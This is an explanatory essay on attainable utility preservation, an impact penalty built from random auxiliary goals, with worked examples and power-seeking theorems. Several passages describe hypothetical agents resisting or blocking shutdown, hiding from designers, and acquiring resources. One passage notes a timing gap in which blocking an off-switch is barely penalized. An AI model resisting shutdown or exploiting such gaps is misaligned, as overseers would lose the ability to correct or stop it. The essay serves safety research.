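# Why Random Auxiliary Rewards Can Stand In for Real Values in Impact Penalties

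## What is an impact penalty built from random goals?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward so that the agent changes the world no more than its task requires. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty for an action depends on how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, which nobody has asked it to pursue. Alexander Matt Turner developed the method as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reported that in small test worlds, AUP agents avoided damage that their instructions never mentioned, even when the other goals were generated from random numbers.

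### The side-effect problem

Designers can usually say what they want an agent to do, but it is much harder to say what it should leave alone. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward depends only on the box. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer will think of every possible harm. An objective that covers only a small part of a large environment implicitly gives the rest zero value, so an agent that optimizes it may do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain on the task.

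Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call this a version of the frame problem, a puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 for AI programs based on logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example in which a program has only the rules that painting an object changes its color and moving an object changes its position. The program cannot infer from these rules that a red object is still red after someone moves it. Somebody has to add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its color, and M actions and N properties require nearly M times N rules of this kind. Logicians have more or less solved this with a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

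The designer of a reward function has a slightly different problem. The robot may predict that the vase will break, but nothing in its reward function makes a broken vase worse than a whole one. The solution is still similar. An impact penalty favors leaving things alone by default, except when the reward for the task outweighs the penalty.

The difficulty has persisted as AI has improved. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that human preferences are too complex to codify. They prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to make a fixed objective about outcomes safe for a very capable agent. Penalizing a specific harm helps somewhat, but someone has to identify the harm first. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested such a penalty on language-model agents whose favors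 could hurt an absent team. Among the favors that could cause this harm, the share that did fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

A more general penalty would apply to any change, but change is hard to measure. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the distance between the world's present state and its starting state, and saw that an agent with this penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. The measured distance also depends on how the world is described, since a spinning fan is unchanging under some descriptions but constantly changing under others.

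Turner's approach starts from why damage is bad. Imagined designers reward a factory robot for assembling widgets but forget to mention the equipment, and the robot breaks an expensive machine while crossing the floor. This is bad because the factory could have used the machine for many plans, including the one the designers had in mind. Turner and colleagues define the *true reward function* as the goal the designers would write down if they could state everything they care about in this factory, including spilled paint and injured workers. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that its specified reward ignores and that lowers what anyone could achieve under the true reward function. The designers cannot write the true reward function down, but if breaking the machine hurts many goals at once, perhaps they can detect the damage by checking how it affects some of the other goals.

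### Terms from reinforcement learning

AUP belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, and its formula uses terms from that field. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the crates are, and whether the machine still works. At each time step the agent picks an *action*, such as moving left, and the world enters a new state.

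A *reward function*, written R, gives a number to each state, or to each combination of a state and an action. It represents a goal by giving high numbers to whatever the goal favors. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) use reward functions this way in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, but warn that this can mislead because, in much of modern training, a reward reinforces whatever computation led to it, and the trained system need not end up with the reward function as its goal. The mathematics of AUP is about agents that do pursue the reward function.

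Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.35 now.

The *attainable utility* of a goal in a given state is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal, starting from that state. Textbooks call it the optimal value. It measures the agent's ability to achieve the goal, so a robot in a working factory has a high attainable utility for making blue widgets even if it never makes one.

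A *Q-value* is the same quantity with the first move fixed. The agent takes some action now, perhaps a silly one, and from the next step onward does its best for the goal. When rewards depend only on the state, the Q-value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected attainable utility of the next state).

The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing, and not every setting has one. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner described an agent that moves down a branching tree and has to choose a branch at every step, closing off the others. This agent can't stand still, so AUP has no obvious point of comparison.

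### The AUP formula

An AUP agent has one goal to pursue, the reward function R that its designers specified. It also has a set of n *auxiliary reward functions*, or auxiliary goals, which serve only for measurement. In state s, the agent's reward for action a is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|,

where Q_i is the Q-value for auxiliary goal number i and the sum runs over all n of them.

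The expression between the bars compares two futures for one auxiliary goal. The agent either takes the action and then pursues the goal as well as it can, or does nothing for one step before pursuing it. The gap between these futures is how much the action changed the agent's ability to achieve the goal. The penalty is the average gap over all the auxiliary goals, and it is always zero for doing nothing. In practice, the agent has to learn estimates of the Q-values.

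Because of the absolute value bars, a gain in ability is penalized as much as an equal loss. Turner and colleagues penalize gains, even though nobody minds a robot getting better at the right goal, because an agent can gain ability by avoiding shutdown. An agent that is switched off cannot achieve anything, so if its designers are about to switch it off, hiding somewhere in the factory raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. If the penalty covered only losses, the agent could hide without being penalized.

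The factor λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for impact. If λ is zero, the agent simply maximizes R, but if λ is very high, the agent does nothing because no task is worth the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how badly the designers think they may have misstated the goal.

The 2019 version divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after a no-op, so that a given λ would have roughly the same effect whether the Q-values were large or small. The formula compares each action with a baseline of doing nothing *at this step*, rather than with the starting state or a history in which the agent never acted.

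### A worked case

A robot works in a factory with three states: the *dock*, the *bench* and the *wreck*. It starts at the dock with a part to deliver, and it can wait there, take a detour to the bench, or take a shortcut to the wreck. The detour delivers the part and leaves all the machines intact, and the robot can return from the bench to the dock at any time. The shortcut delivers the part sooner but smashes a press, and the robot can't return from the wreck. The designers reward delivery once, with 1 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the slower detour, but they forgot to account for the press.

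We now add two auxiliary goals with arbitrary rewards and set γ to 0.9. Goal 1 gives the dock 0.3, the bench 0.8 and the wreck 0.2. Staying at the bench forever is best for this goal and is worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8, while staying in the wreck forever is worth 2. From the dock, the Q-value is therefore 0.3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5 for the detour and 0.3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1 for the shortcut. Waiting one step and then going to the bench is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.05. Goal 2 gives the dock 0.5, the bench 0.1 and the wreck 0.3, and we calculate the other column the same way.

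| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of waiting (no-op) | 7.05 | 5.00 |
| Q-value of the detour | 7.50 | 4.64 |
| Q-value of the shortcut | 2.10 | 3.20 |
| Change caused by the detour | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Change caused by the shortcut | 4.95 | 1.80 |

The average change is 0.405 for the detour and 3.375 for the shortcut. With λ at 0.2, the detour earns 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.405 ≈ 0.82, the shortcut earns 1 − 0.2 × 3.375 ≈ 0.33, and waiting earns 0, so the robot takes the detour. Without the penalty, it would have taken the shortcut and smashed the press, because the shortcut's reward is 0.1 higher.

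The formula counts change in either direction, so it also penalizes the detour, even though the detour helps with goal 1. λ therefore cannot be too high. In this factory, any value between about 0.03 and 2.2 produces the detour. Below that range the robot takes the shortcut, and above it the robot never leaves the dock. A different draw of numbers would shift the range, and a goal that happened to favor the wreck would add much less to the shortcut's penalty.

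### Why ability matters: the designers will correct the goal later

Turner and colleagues explain why it is enough for the agent to stay able to do the right thing, even though the designers want it to actually do it. They treat writing a reward function as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers specify a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct the function after seeing what went wrong. Success is measured by the true reward function over the whole game.

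Seen this way, some mistakes are much worse than others. If a bad specification sends the factory robot to the wrong place, the designers fix the specification and the robot turns around, having lost a few minutes. If the bad specification leads the robot to break the machine, the designers can fix the specification just as quickly, but the corrected robot no longer has the machine to work with. So in the early rounds, when the goal is probably wrong, the agent should above all preserve its ability to do well in later rounds.

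Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli later formalized this picture. In their problem, a human knows the true reward function and announces it at some unknown later time. Until then, an AI assistant has to act knowing only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. They prove that the assistant's best policy balances the reward it expects to collect while it waits against its average ability to pursue whatever goal is announced (a quantity closely tied to what Turner calls POWER). A driver for a ride service does something similar between customers by waiting close to many likely pickups.

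The proof supports the general idea of AUP more than its particular formula. Its authors say that they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to their problem, and that choosing the baseline and the absolute value remains "more of an art than a science." The argument also assumes that the designers will be present to notice mistakes and still able to correct them.

The method also differs from the proof in the goals it uses. The assistant in the formal problem protects its ability to pursue goals that the human might plausibly announce, while the first AUP agents did so for goals that no human would ever announce.

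### What "random" means, and why it is puzzling

In the 2019 experiments, a randomly generated reward function was a list of numbers, one for each state, with each number drawn independently and evenly from the range 0 to 1. Consider what such a goal looks like. A state with the crate by the wall and the robot two squares away might get 0.91, and the state with the robot one square closer might get 0.07. The goal is not *about* crates or anything else that a person would recognize. (For later experiments in much larger worlds, Turner's team needed another way of generating random goals, because Q-values for goals this shapeless would have taken far too much experience to learn.)

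These goals carry no information about what the designers want. Suppose two factories have the same layout, but one owner values the press and the other wants it destroyed. The random goals come from the same distribution in both factories, so the two robots face the same average penalty for smashing the press.

The designers do give the agent a little information by comparing each action with inaction. In the AXRP interview, Turner pointed out that this amounts to telling the agent that doing nothing would keep it able to do the right thing. This assumption about the setting can be false, but the designers don't have to account for presses or vases one by one in the penalty.

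The hope behind the method, as Turner (2022) writes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one. It is not obvious why this should work. If a robot's ability to achieve one goal had nothing to do with its ability to achieve another, the designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't break things." Yet in the small test worlds, a handful sufficed. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner what the ability to do random things has to do with anything people care about. Turner offered some intuitions but admitted to having had no idea of the formal answer when writing the first paper.

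## Why would a random goal register damage that nobody mentioned?

When Filan asked Turner this question on AXRP, Turner answered informally that an agent's ability to do one thing tends to go along with its ability to do another. An agent that dies can do neither, and an agent that gets a speed boost can probably do both better. *Conservative Agency* gives more everyday examples. If you go hiking, you can't get to the airport as quickly, and time spent reading a paper can't be spent learning woodworking. Catching a plane and learning woodworking have almost nothing in common as goals, but a person has to pursue both with the same body and the same limited time.

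### One world, one set of means

Just before the factory robot acts, there is a set of futures it could still bring about, each a whole sequence of states. This set depends on where the robot stands, which machines work and how the world responds to its actions, but not on the goal. The goal only determines which of these futures the robot picks. A goal's attainable utility is the value of the best future in the set, scored by that goal's rewards.

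A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its *successor measure* is the amount of time the agent can expect to spend in each state when following that policy, with later time discounted. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) explain in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that multiplying the time in each state by the reward there, then adding up the results, gives the policy's Q-value for any reward function. The same successor measures are therefore available for a random goal and the true goal, and only the rewards differ.

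If an action only removes possible futures, the best one left can't be better than the best one before, whatever the goal is. So the action can't help any goal, and it hurts every goal whose best future it removes. The more futures it removes, the more goals it is likely to hurt.

Could an action also add futures? In a world that stays still while the robot waits, it can't. After waiting for one step, the robot can still take the same action, so waiting keeps everything the action could lead to, one step later. The most that the action can give any goal is a head start of one step, whereas what it takes away may be gone for good. (A robot whose designers are about to switch it off is not in a world like this, since waiting is what removes its futures.)

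This reasoning underlies the factory example, in which breaking one machine hurts many plans at once. Turner and colleagues also apply it to spilled paint and broken vases. It seems plausible for factories, but it doesn't yet explain why *random* goals work, because a goal that gives every state an arbitrary number isn't about paint or vases.

### A model with four outcomes

In a toy model that doesn't come from the AUP papers, a robot can bring about any one of four final outcomes. A random goal gives each outcome a reward, drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. Statisticians call such rewards *IID uniform* (IID means "independent and identically distributed").

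If the robot can choose among k outcomes, the best one is worth k/(k + 1) on average. This is because k random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one gap lies above the highest point. The best of four outcomes is therefore worth 0.8 on average. (Turner's POWER is a more general average of this kind.) If an action destroys some of the outcomes, the best remaining one is worth less on average.

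| Outcomes destroyed | Average value of the best one left | Average loss | Chance that a given goal loses value | Chance that at least one of five goals does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1/4 | 76% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 1/2 | 97% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3/4 | over 99% |

A goal loses value only if the action destroys its favorite outcome, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the favorite. If the action destroys one outcome, a single goal therefore has a 1/4 chance of losing value. The chance that all five goals keep their favorites is (3/4)⁵, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one goal loses value is about 76%.

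Destroying three outcomes causes six times the average loss of destroying one. It affects three times as many goals, and the loss for each affected goal is twice as large (0.4 instead of 0.2), because a good second choice is less likely to remain.

This helps explain why a handful of random goals was enough in the small test worlds. Turner and colleagues needed only five in one of these worlds, and took this as evidence that the values of different goals are correlated. In the toy model, five goals are usually enough even though none of them is about avoiding side effects. A goal registers the damage if the action destroys its favorite outcome, so if the action destroys half of the outcomes, half of all possible goals will register it.

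Real damage often destroys about half of the possible outcomes, if we count full states of the world. Suppose a room has 20 places for the robot to stand and one vase, which is either whole or broken. There are 40 states, and breaking the vase puts 20 of them out of reach forever. With ten vases there are 20,480 states, and breaking any one vase still removes half of them. So the number of random goals needed to catch a breakage doesn't have to grow with the world. On AXRP, Turner mentioned the worry that it would, because a bigger world has more things to do in it.

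The size of the loss is less encouraging, because it can be very small. Suppose the robot goes to its highest-reward state and stays there, ignoring travel time. In the room with one vase, breaking it lowers the reward under a random goal by about 0.023 per step on average. In the room with ten vases, breaking one lowers it by only about 0.00005, because the robot can still reach 10,240 states, and one of them will be almost as good as the best.

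Narrow damage is even harder to catch. Suppose the factory has molds for a thousand different parts, each part is one possible outcome, and the robot crushes one mold. Only one random goal in a thousand loses anything. A set of five goals has a 0.5% chance of including one that does, and it would take 693 goals to raise that chance to 50%. If the crushed mold was for the one part the factory's customers want, the true goal has lost nearly everything, but the penalty based on five random goals is almost certainly zero.

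### What is correlated with what?

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues suspect that the optimal value at a state is "heavily correlated across reward functions." The claim is easy to misread because, in one sense, random goals are not correlated at all.

If we know that an action destroys two of the four outcomes and we draw two goals independently, each goal loses value with probability 1/2, and both do with probability 1/4. If we then find out that goal A lost value, the chance that goal B did is still 1/2, because we already knew what the action does and the two goals' numbers were drawn separately.

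Now suppose we don't know which action the robot took. A coin flip decides whether it steps aside, which destroys nothing, or smashes the press, which destroys three of the four outcomes. The chance that goal B lost value is 3/8. If we then learn that goal A lost value, the robot must have smashed the press, so the chance for goal B rises to 3/4. Across the two actions, the correlation between "A loses value" and "B loses value" is 0.6, even though the goals are as unrelated as before.

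The correlation that matters for AUP is therefore across actions and states, and it exists because some actions remove far more options than others. Similarly, an agent can do well on most goals from a state with many possible futures, but badly from a dead end. In the factory example with the dock, the bench and the wreck, both auxiliary goals had their lowest Q-value for the shortcut to the wreck, though their rewards were arbitrary numbers.

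An agent choosing between actions needs this kind of correlation to tell which one removes more. If smashing the press destroys everything that denting it would and more, the ranking doesn't depend on luck, because smashing it would set back every goal at least as much as denting it would.

In SafeLife, a set of large grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a single random goal seemed to be enough. Turner and colleagues suspected that this was because destroying patterns in those worlds lowers the value of a wide range of goals, and so usually lowers the value of any one goal picked at random. In the toy model, a single goal fails to register the loss of one outcome in four 75% of the time, and the loss of three in four 25% of the time. So one goal is reliable only if the damage is very broad or the goal has more structure than a list of independent numbers.

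### What follows for the true goal

If the true reward function were a random draw, the average loss over many random goals would estimate its expected loss. It isn't, so we have to ask what we can still learn about it from the penalty.

In a world that stays still when the robot waits, an action with a large penalty has removed some possible outcomes, because no goal can gain more than the value of being one step ahead. The true goal has then either lost value or its best outcome happened to survive. If an action destroys three of four outcomes, for example, the true goal loses nothing only if the fourth was its best. This does happen, since people demolish buildings on purpose. I think most of us would consider it unlikely in a random factory accident, but that judgment relies on knowing that people usually prefer working machines to wrecks, and the random goals contain no such knowledge.

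The true goal may also lose much more than the average random goal. When an action destroys a random goal's best outcome, the second-best is worth 0.6 on average, compared with 0.8 for the best. For human goals, the second-best outcome can be much worse. In the factory, for instance, a future with an injured worker is no substitute for one without. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 to one of the four outcomes and 0 to the rest. Destroying one outcome at random removes the rewarded one only a quarter of the time, but the loss is then 1, so the average loss is 0.25, compared with 0.05 for a random goal.

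We learn much less from a small penalty than from a large one. If an action destroyed 45% of all outcomes, there would still be a 5% chance that the favorite outcomes of five random goals would all survive. With 300 goals, the chance is still 5% if the action destroys 1% of all outcomes. That 1% can include everything people care about, since most differences between full states, such as the positions of air molecules, don't matter to anyone.

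### Why reversible moves cost little

There is also a result that holds for every goal, random or not. It is a short proposition in the appendix of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Suppose that the agent can get from state s to state s′ with certainty, and back again, in at most k steps each way. Then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities in the two states differ by at most

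(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

To see why, let V(s) be the goal's attainable utility at s, and suppose V(s′) is greater than V(s). An agent at s can walk to s′ in k steps and carry on from there. Even if it collects no reward on the way, V(s) is at least γᵏ × V(s′), so the difference is at most (1 − γᵏ) × V(s′). V(s′) is at most 1/(1 − γ), the value of collecting a reward of 1 at every step forever. Substituting this gives the bound, and the same argument with the states swapped covers the opposite case.

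In the first AUP experiments γ was 0.996, so the maximum value of any goal was 1/0.004 = 250. If the robot can undo a move in two steps, the bound is about 2, or less than 1% of that maximum. When the number of steps k needed to reverse a change is small, the change lowers a goal's value by at most about k steps of reward. If the robot stays where it is when it does nothing, the AUP penalty has the same bound before λ scales it.

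We can check this against the factory example, where γ was 0.9. The dock and the bench are one step apart in both directions, so the limit is 1. The detour changed the two goals by 0.45 and 0.36. The shortcut changed them by 4.95 and 1.80, and it has no such limit because the robot can't come back from the wreck.

The bound explains how AUP can avoid a problem with penalties that apply to any change. Those penalties treat a box that the robot has moved but could move back much like a box it has permanently wedged into a corner. According to Turner and colleagues, an AUP agent in SafeLife could push crates around with little penalty because it could put them back later. Another agent, which was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state, was more constrained and earned less reward.

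The proposition implies that requiring the robot to stay able to return to its starting state would also limit the damage to the true goal, with no need for random goals. But Turner and colleagues point out that returning to the starting state is often impossible. A robot that has baked a cake, for example, can't get the ingredients back. AUP can still compare irreversible actions and favor the one that least reduces the robot's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals.

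The proposition limits the penalty for reversible actions but sets no minimum for irreversible ones, so it doesn't prove the paper's description of the AUP penalty as, in theory, proportional to irreversibility. The crushed mold, for example, is permanent damage that sets back almost no goals. The proposition also requires the agent to be able to restore the exact state. If the state includes a clock that only runs forward, the agent can never do this, and the bound doesn't apply.

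For AUP to work, permanent damage has to change a random goal's attainable value noticeably more than ordinary movement does. At γ = 0.996, permanently losing three outcomes out of four lowers that value by about 0.3 × 250 = 75 on average, while the move that takes two steps to undo changes it by at most 2. Breaking the vase in the room with 40 states lowers it by about 6, which is still clearly more. In the room with ten vases, however, breaking a vase lowers it by only about 0.01, and a single harmless step can easily change it by more than that. Raising λ doesn't help, because it scales the penalty for the harmless step by the same factor. So IID uniform goals give a strong signal of damage in a small world, but harmless movement can obscure that signal in a large one.

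The discount factor also matters, because the less an agent values the distant future, the harder it is to distinguish a temporary setback from permanent damage. In SafeLife, γ was 0.97, so a goal could be worth at most about 33, and a move that takes two steps to undo could reduce that by up to 6%.

### Shared structure in other work on reinforcement learning

Research unrelated to side effects has also found that the values of different goals share structure. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single system to estimate the value of any state for any goal, including goals absent from its training data. They laid out the values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. In a maze of four rooms, where each goal was to reach a particular square, they could roughly rebuild the table from only three numbers per state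 and three per goal. One of the three seemed to indicate whether a square was in a corner or further inside, and the other two seemed to indicate the room. In another small world, a system trained on half of the possible goals did usefully well on the other half.

Turner and colleagues suggest that a correlation between values might explain why this works, but the connection is weaker than it looks. Neighboring squares are similar goals because you go to nearly the same place for each, whereas IID uniform goals have no neighbors. Even in the maze, you can't work out one goal's column from another's alone. You also need the three numbers for the new goal, and nobody has those for the true reward function.

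Random rewards have also been used as training signals. In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) had agents predict the values of many random rewards while learning to play Atari games. They prove that, for an idealized learner with an unlimited number of these predictions, the agent's internal features settle into a pattern that depends on how the environment moves from one state to the next. The extra predictions helped most clearly where real rewards were rare, notably in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although learning was unstable in *Seaquest*. The choice of random rewards also matters. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, with one common training method in a four-room world, mutually orthogonal random rewards recovered the environment's structure best, provided there were enough of them.

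Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, went further and trained agents on recorded data using only random rewards. Without further training, the agents could carry out new tasks, such as walking a simulated robot through a maze or operating a robot arm in a kitchen. But Frans and colleagues avoided completely random functions, because these can't be compressed into a short description. They used a mixture of rewards for reaching a given state, random linear functions and small random neural networks. Their success is therefore evidence for random goals with some structure, which the goals of the first AUP agents lacked.

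Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, is more hopeful about unstructured rewards and shows how to find the best features for "white noise" rewards, which are independent from state to state like those of the first AUP agents. These features still carry information because the environment's dynamics shape them, even when the rewards contain no information about the task. But Ollivier warns that training only on rewards of this general type can produce surprisingly narrow features.

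These results all show how well shared features work on average or on a sample of tasks, but a designer using AUP is worried about one particular goal. Zheng and colleagues examined a leading method for learning one set of features for all rewards. They prove that an exact version needs at least as many features as there are combinations of states and actions. With fewer features, as any practical version must have in a large world, there are always some reward functions for which the method's estimates of the optimal Q-values are arbitrarily far off. Good results on random goals can't rule out that the true reward function is one of these.

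## What does instrumental convergence contribute?

Some changes matter for almost any goal an agent could have. AI safety researchers called this *instrumental convergence* well before Turner built a penalty from random goals. Turner later formalized the idea in theorems, which help explain when an important change should matter for every goal in a small random set.

### Means that most goals share

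Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives," tendencies that appear unless the designers counteract them. A talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost every goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care whether anyone gets hurt.

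In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because not filing would interfere with many of their other goals. Similarly, an AI agent that places no value on its own survival can still have a reason to survive if it could advance its goal later.

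In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the instrumental convergence thesis combines two claims: that certain means would help with many goals, and that many agents would actually pursue those means. The second doesn't follow from the first. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. This is a serious objection to the arguments Thorstad targets, which conclude that AI agents will disempower humanity.

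It matters much less for AUP, which uses its auxiliary goals only for measurement and so needs only the first claim. Shutdown can greatly reduce how well a random goal could be achieved, even if no agent would ever resist shutdown to pursue that goal.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a distribution of reward functions R,

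POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)],

where V_R(s) is the attainable utility of goal R at s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, since it can't control that. The factor in front converts a discounted total into something like an average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

The paper illustrates this with a small graph, shown here with simpler labels and without the doorways to the two rooms. A circular arrow means the agent can stay in that state.

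```
             A ↺  ⇄  B        left room
           ↗
    start  →  off ↺
           ↘
             C ↺  ⇄  D ↺      right room
```

The agent has to choose one of three exits and can't come back. It can never leave the off state. In the left room it can stay in A, but after each visit to B it has to return to A. In the right room it can stay in either state.

The table shows the POWER of one state behind each exit for IID uniform rewards, calculated with the paper's formulas. The last column shows the share of reward functions drawn this way for which each exit is best when γ is very close to 1.

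| Exit | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Share of goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left (state A) | 0.59 | 29% |
| Right (state C) | 0.67 | 47% |

The off state offers one random reward, which is 0.5 on average. State C offers the better of two, which is 0.67 on average. State A is in between because the agent can collect B's reward only every other step.

Staying on is best for 76% of these goals, but switching off is best for the other 24%. Convergence is therefore only a tendency, and not a very strong one in a graph this small.

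### Why a large change in power forces a large penalty

Write ΔQ_i for the change that an action causes in the Q-value of auxiliary goal i, compared with doing nothing. For any set of n goals,

(1/n) × Σ |ΔQ_i| ≥ |(1/n) × Σ ΔQ_i|.

The left side is the AUP penalty before λ scales it, and the right side is the size of the change in average attainable utility. Gains and losses can cancel only on the right side, where we average them before taking the absolute value. Turner proves a version of this result for a distribution of goals in an appendix to the thesis.

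If every state has the same average reward, as it does with IID uniform goals, we can rewrite the right side in terms of POWER:

expected penalty ≥ λ × (γ²/(1 − γ)) × |change in expected POWER|.

At γ = 0.996, the multiplier γ²/(1 − γ) is about 248. An action that changes POWER by 0.1 therefore has an expected penalty of at least about 25 before scaling, while an action that the agent can undo in two steps has a penalty of at most about 2.

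In the factory example, the shortcut lowered both auxiliary goals, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The detour raised one goal by 0.45 and lowered the other by 0.36, so the average change was only 0.045, but the penalty was based on the average size of the changes, 0.405, which is nine times as large. A large change in power therefore guarantees a large penalty, but a large penalty can also occur when power changes only a little.

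Turner interprets the penalty as coming mainly from gains and losses of power, with a much smaller contribution from moving around. The lower bound supports the claim about power, and the limit on the penalty for reversible moves supports the claim about movement.

These two results don't cover actions that permanently swap one set of options for another. Suppose a conveyor belt will carry the robot into a sealed room with 20 places to stand, unless the robot steps off into a different sealed room that also has 20 places. The robot has the same POWER in both rooms. But for a random goal, the rewards at the best place in each room differ by about 0.046 per step on average, which at γ = 0.996 adds up to a penalty of about 12. If each room has only one place to stand, the average difference is 1/3 per step and the penalty is about 83, though POWER is still the same in both rooms. Turner's reading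 therefore works best when the agent has plenty of options either way.

All of these figures are averages over every possible random goal, but a designer draws only a few. Turner also bounds the sampling error. In an environment of any size, 185 random goals are enough for a 95% chance that the per-step penalty is within 0.1 of its true average. With five goals, the same bound guarantees only that the error is below about 0.6, which is nearly useless for a penalty between 0 and 1. So if five goals are enough in practice, it must be because most of them give similar penalties.

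### The clearest case: shutdown

Suppose the robot can reach any of 20 places and stay there, and γ is close enough to 1 that we can ignore travel time. If someone switches it off, it stays in a single off state, which has its own random reward. The robot scores higher on a goal by being off only if the off state has the highest of the 21 rewards, and the chance of that is 1 in 21.

The best of the 20 places is worth 0.952 per step on average, and the off state is worth 0.5. Shutdown therefore lowers average attainable utility by 0.452 per step, while the average *absolute* change is 0.457. The lower bound is almost exact here because shutdown lowers attainable utility for nearly every goal. At γ = 0.996, the penalty is about 114 out of a possible 250.

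A few random goals are also enough to detect the change. About 86% of random goals change in value by more than 0.1 per step, so the chance that five random goals all change by less is below 1 in 10,000.

The penalty is the same when the robot blocks a shutdown. If the designers are about to switch it off, doing nothing leads to the off state, so blocking the switch changes attainable utility by the same 0.457 per step. The tendency that worried Omohundro makes this penalty reliable, because the more goals would benefit from avoiding shutdown, the more likely a random sample is to detect the attempt. Turner and colleagues tested an agent in a small gridworld where it could disable its off-switch.

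However, the full penalty for blocking the switch applies only at the robot's last chance to block it. The Q-value of the no-op measures how well the robot can do on an auxiliary goal if it does nothing for one step and then pursues that goal optimally. If the robot could block the switch just as easily on the next step, waiting barely reduces how well it can achieve the auxiliary goals, so the penalty for blocking the switch now is small.

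### What the theorems say, and what they need

The main theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* compare two choices that lead to separate parts of an environment. Suppose we can relabel states so that everything the agent could do after the second choice matches something it could do after the first. Then the first choice keeps at least as many options open, and most reward functions favor it.

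"Most" here means that for every reward function, if we rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions strictly favor the first choice as strictly favor the second.

The two rooms in the graph show why. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 to A and B and 0 to everything else. The left exit is then best. If we swap A's reward with C's and B's with D's, the right exit becomes best. The same swap turns every goal that favors the left room into a different goal that favors the right. But some goals that favor the right room still favor it after the swap. Suppose D is worth 1, A is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth 0. With γ close to 1, the right room is better. After the swap, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0.8, and the right room is still better because the agent can't stay in B. By this count, more goals favor the right room than the left.

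For agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, a related theorem compares only the states or cycles where the agent could end up. Shutdown is usually a single final state, so other final states easily outnumber it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a position in *Pac-Man* where going left kills the agent immediately and leaves it on a frozen "game over" screen. The agent can reach thousands of other endings by going in other directions, so most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's score.

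The lower bound on the penalty doesn't depend on these theorems, since the inequality holds for any numbers. The theorems let us tell which actions change power without calculating any values. They are also especially simple for the goals that the first AUP agents used, which had IID rewards. Rearranging the states doesn't change an IID distribution, so we can drop the word "most" and say that a state with more options, in the sense of the theorem, has at least as much POWER.

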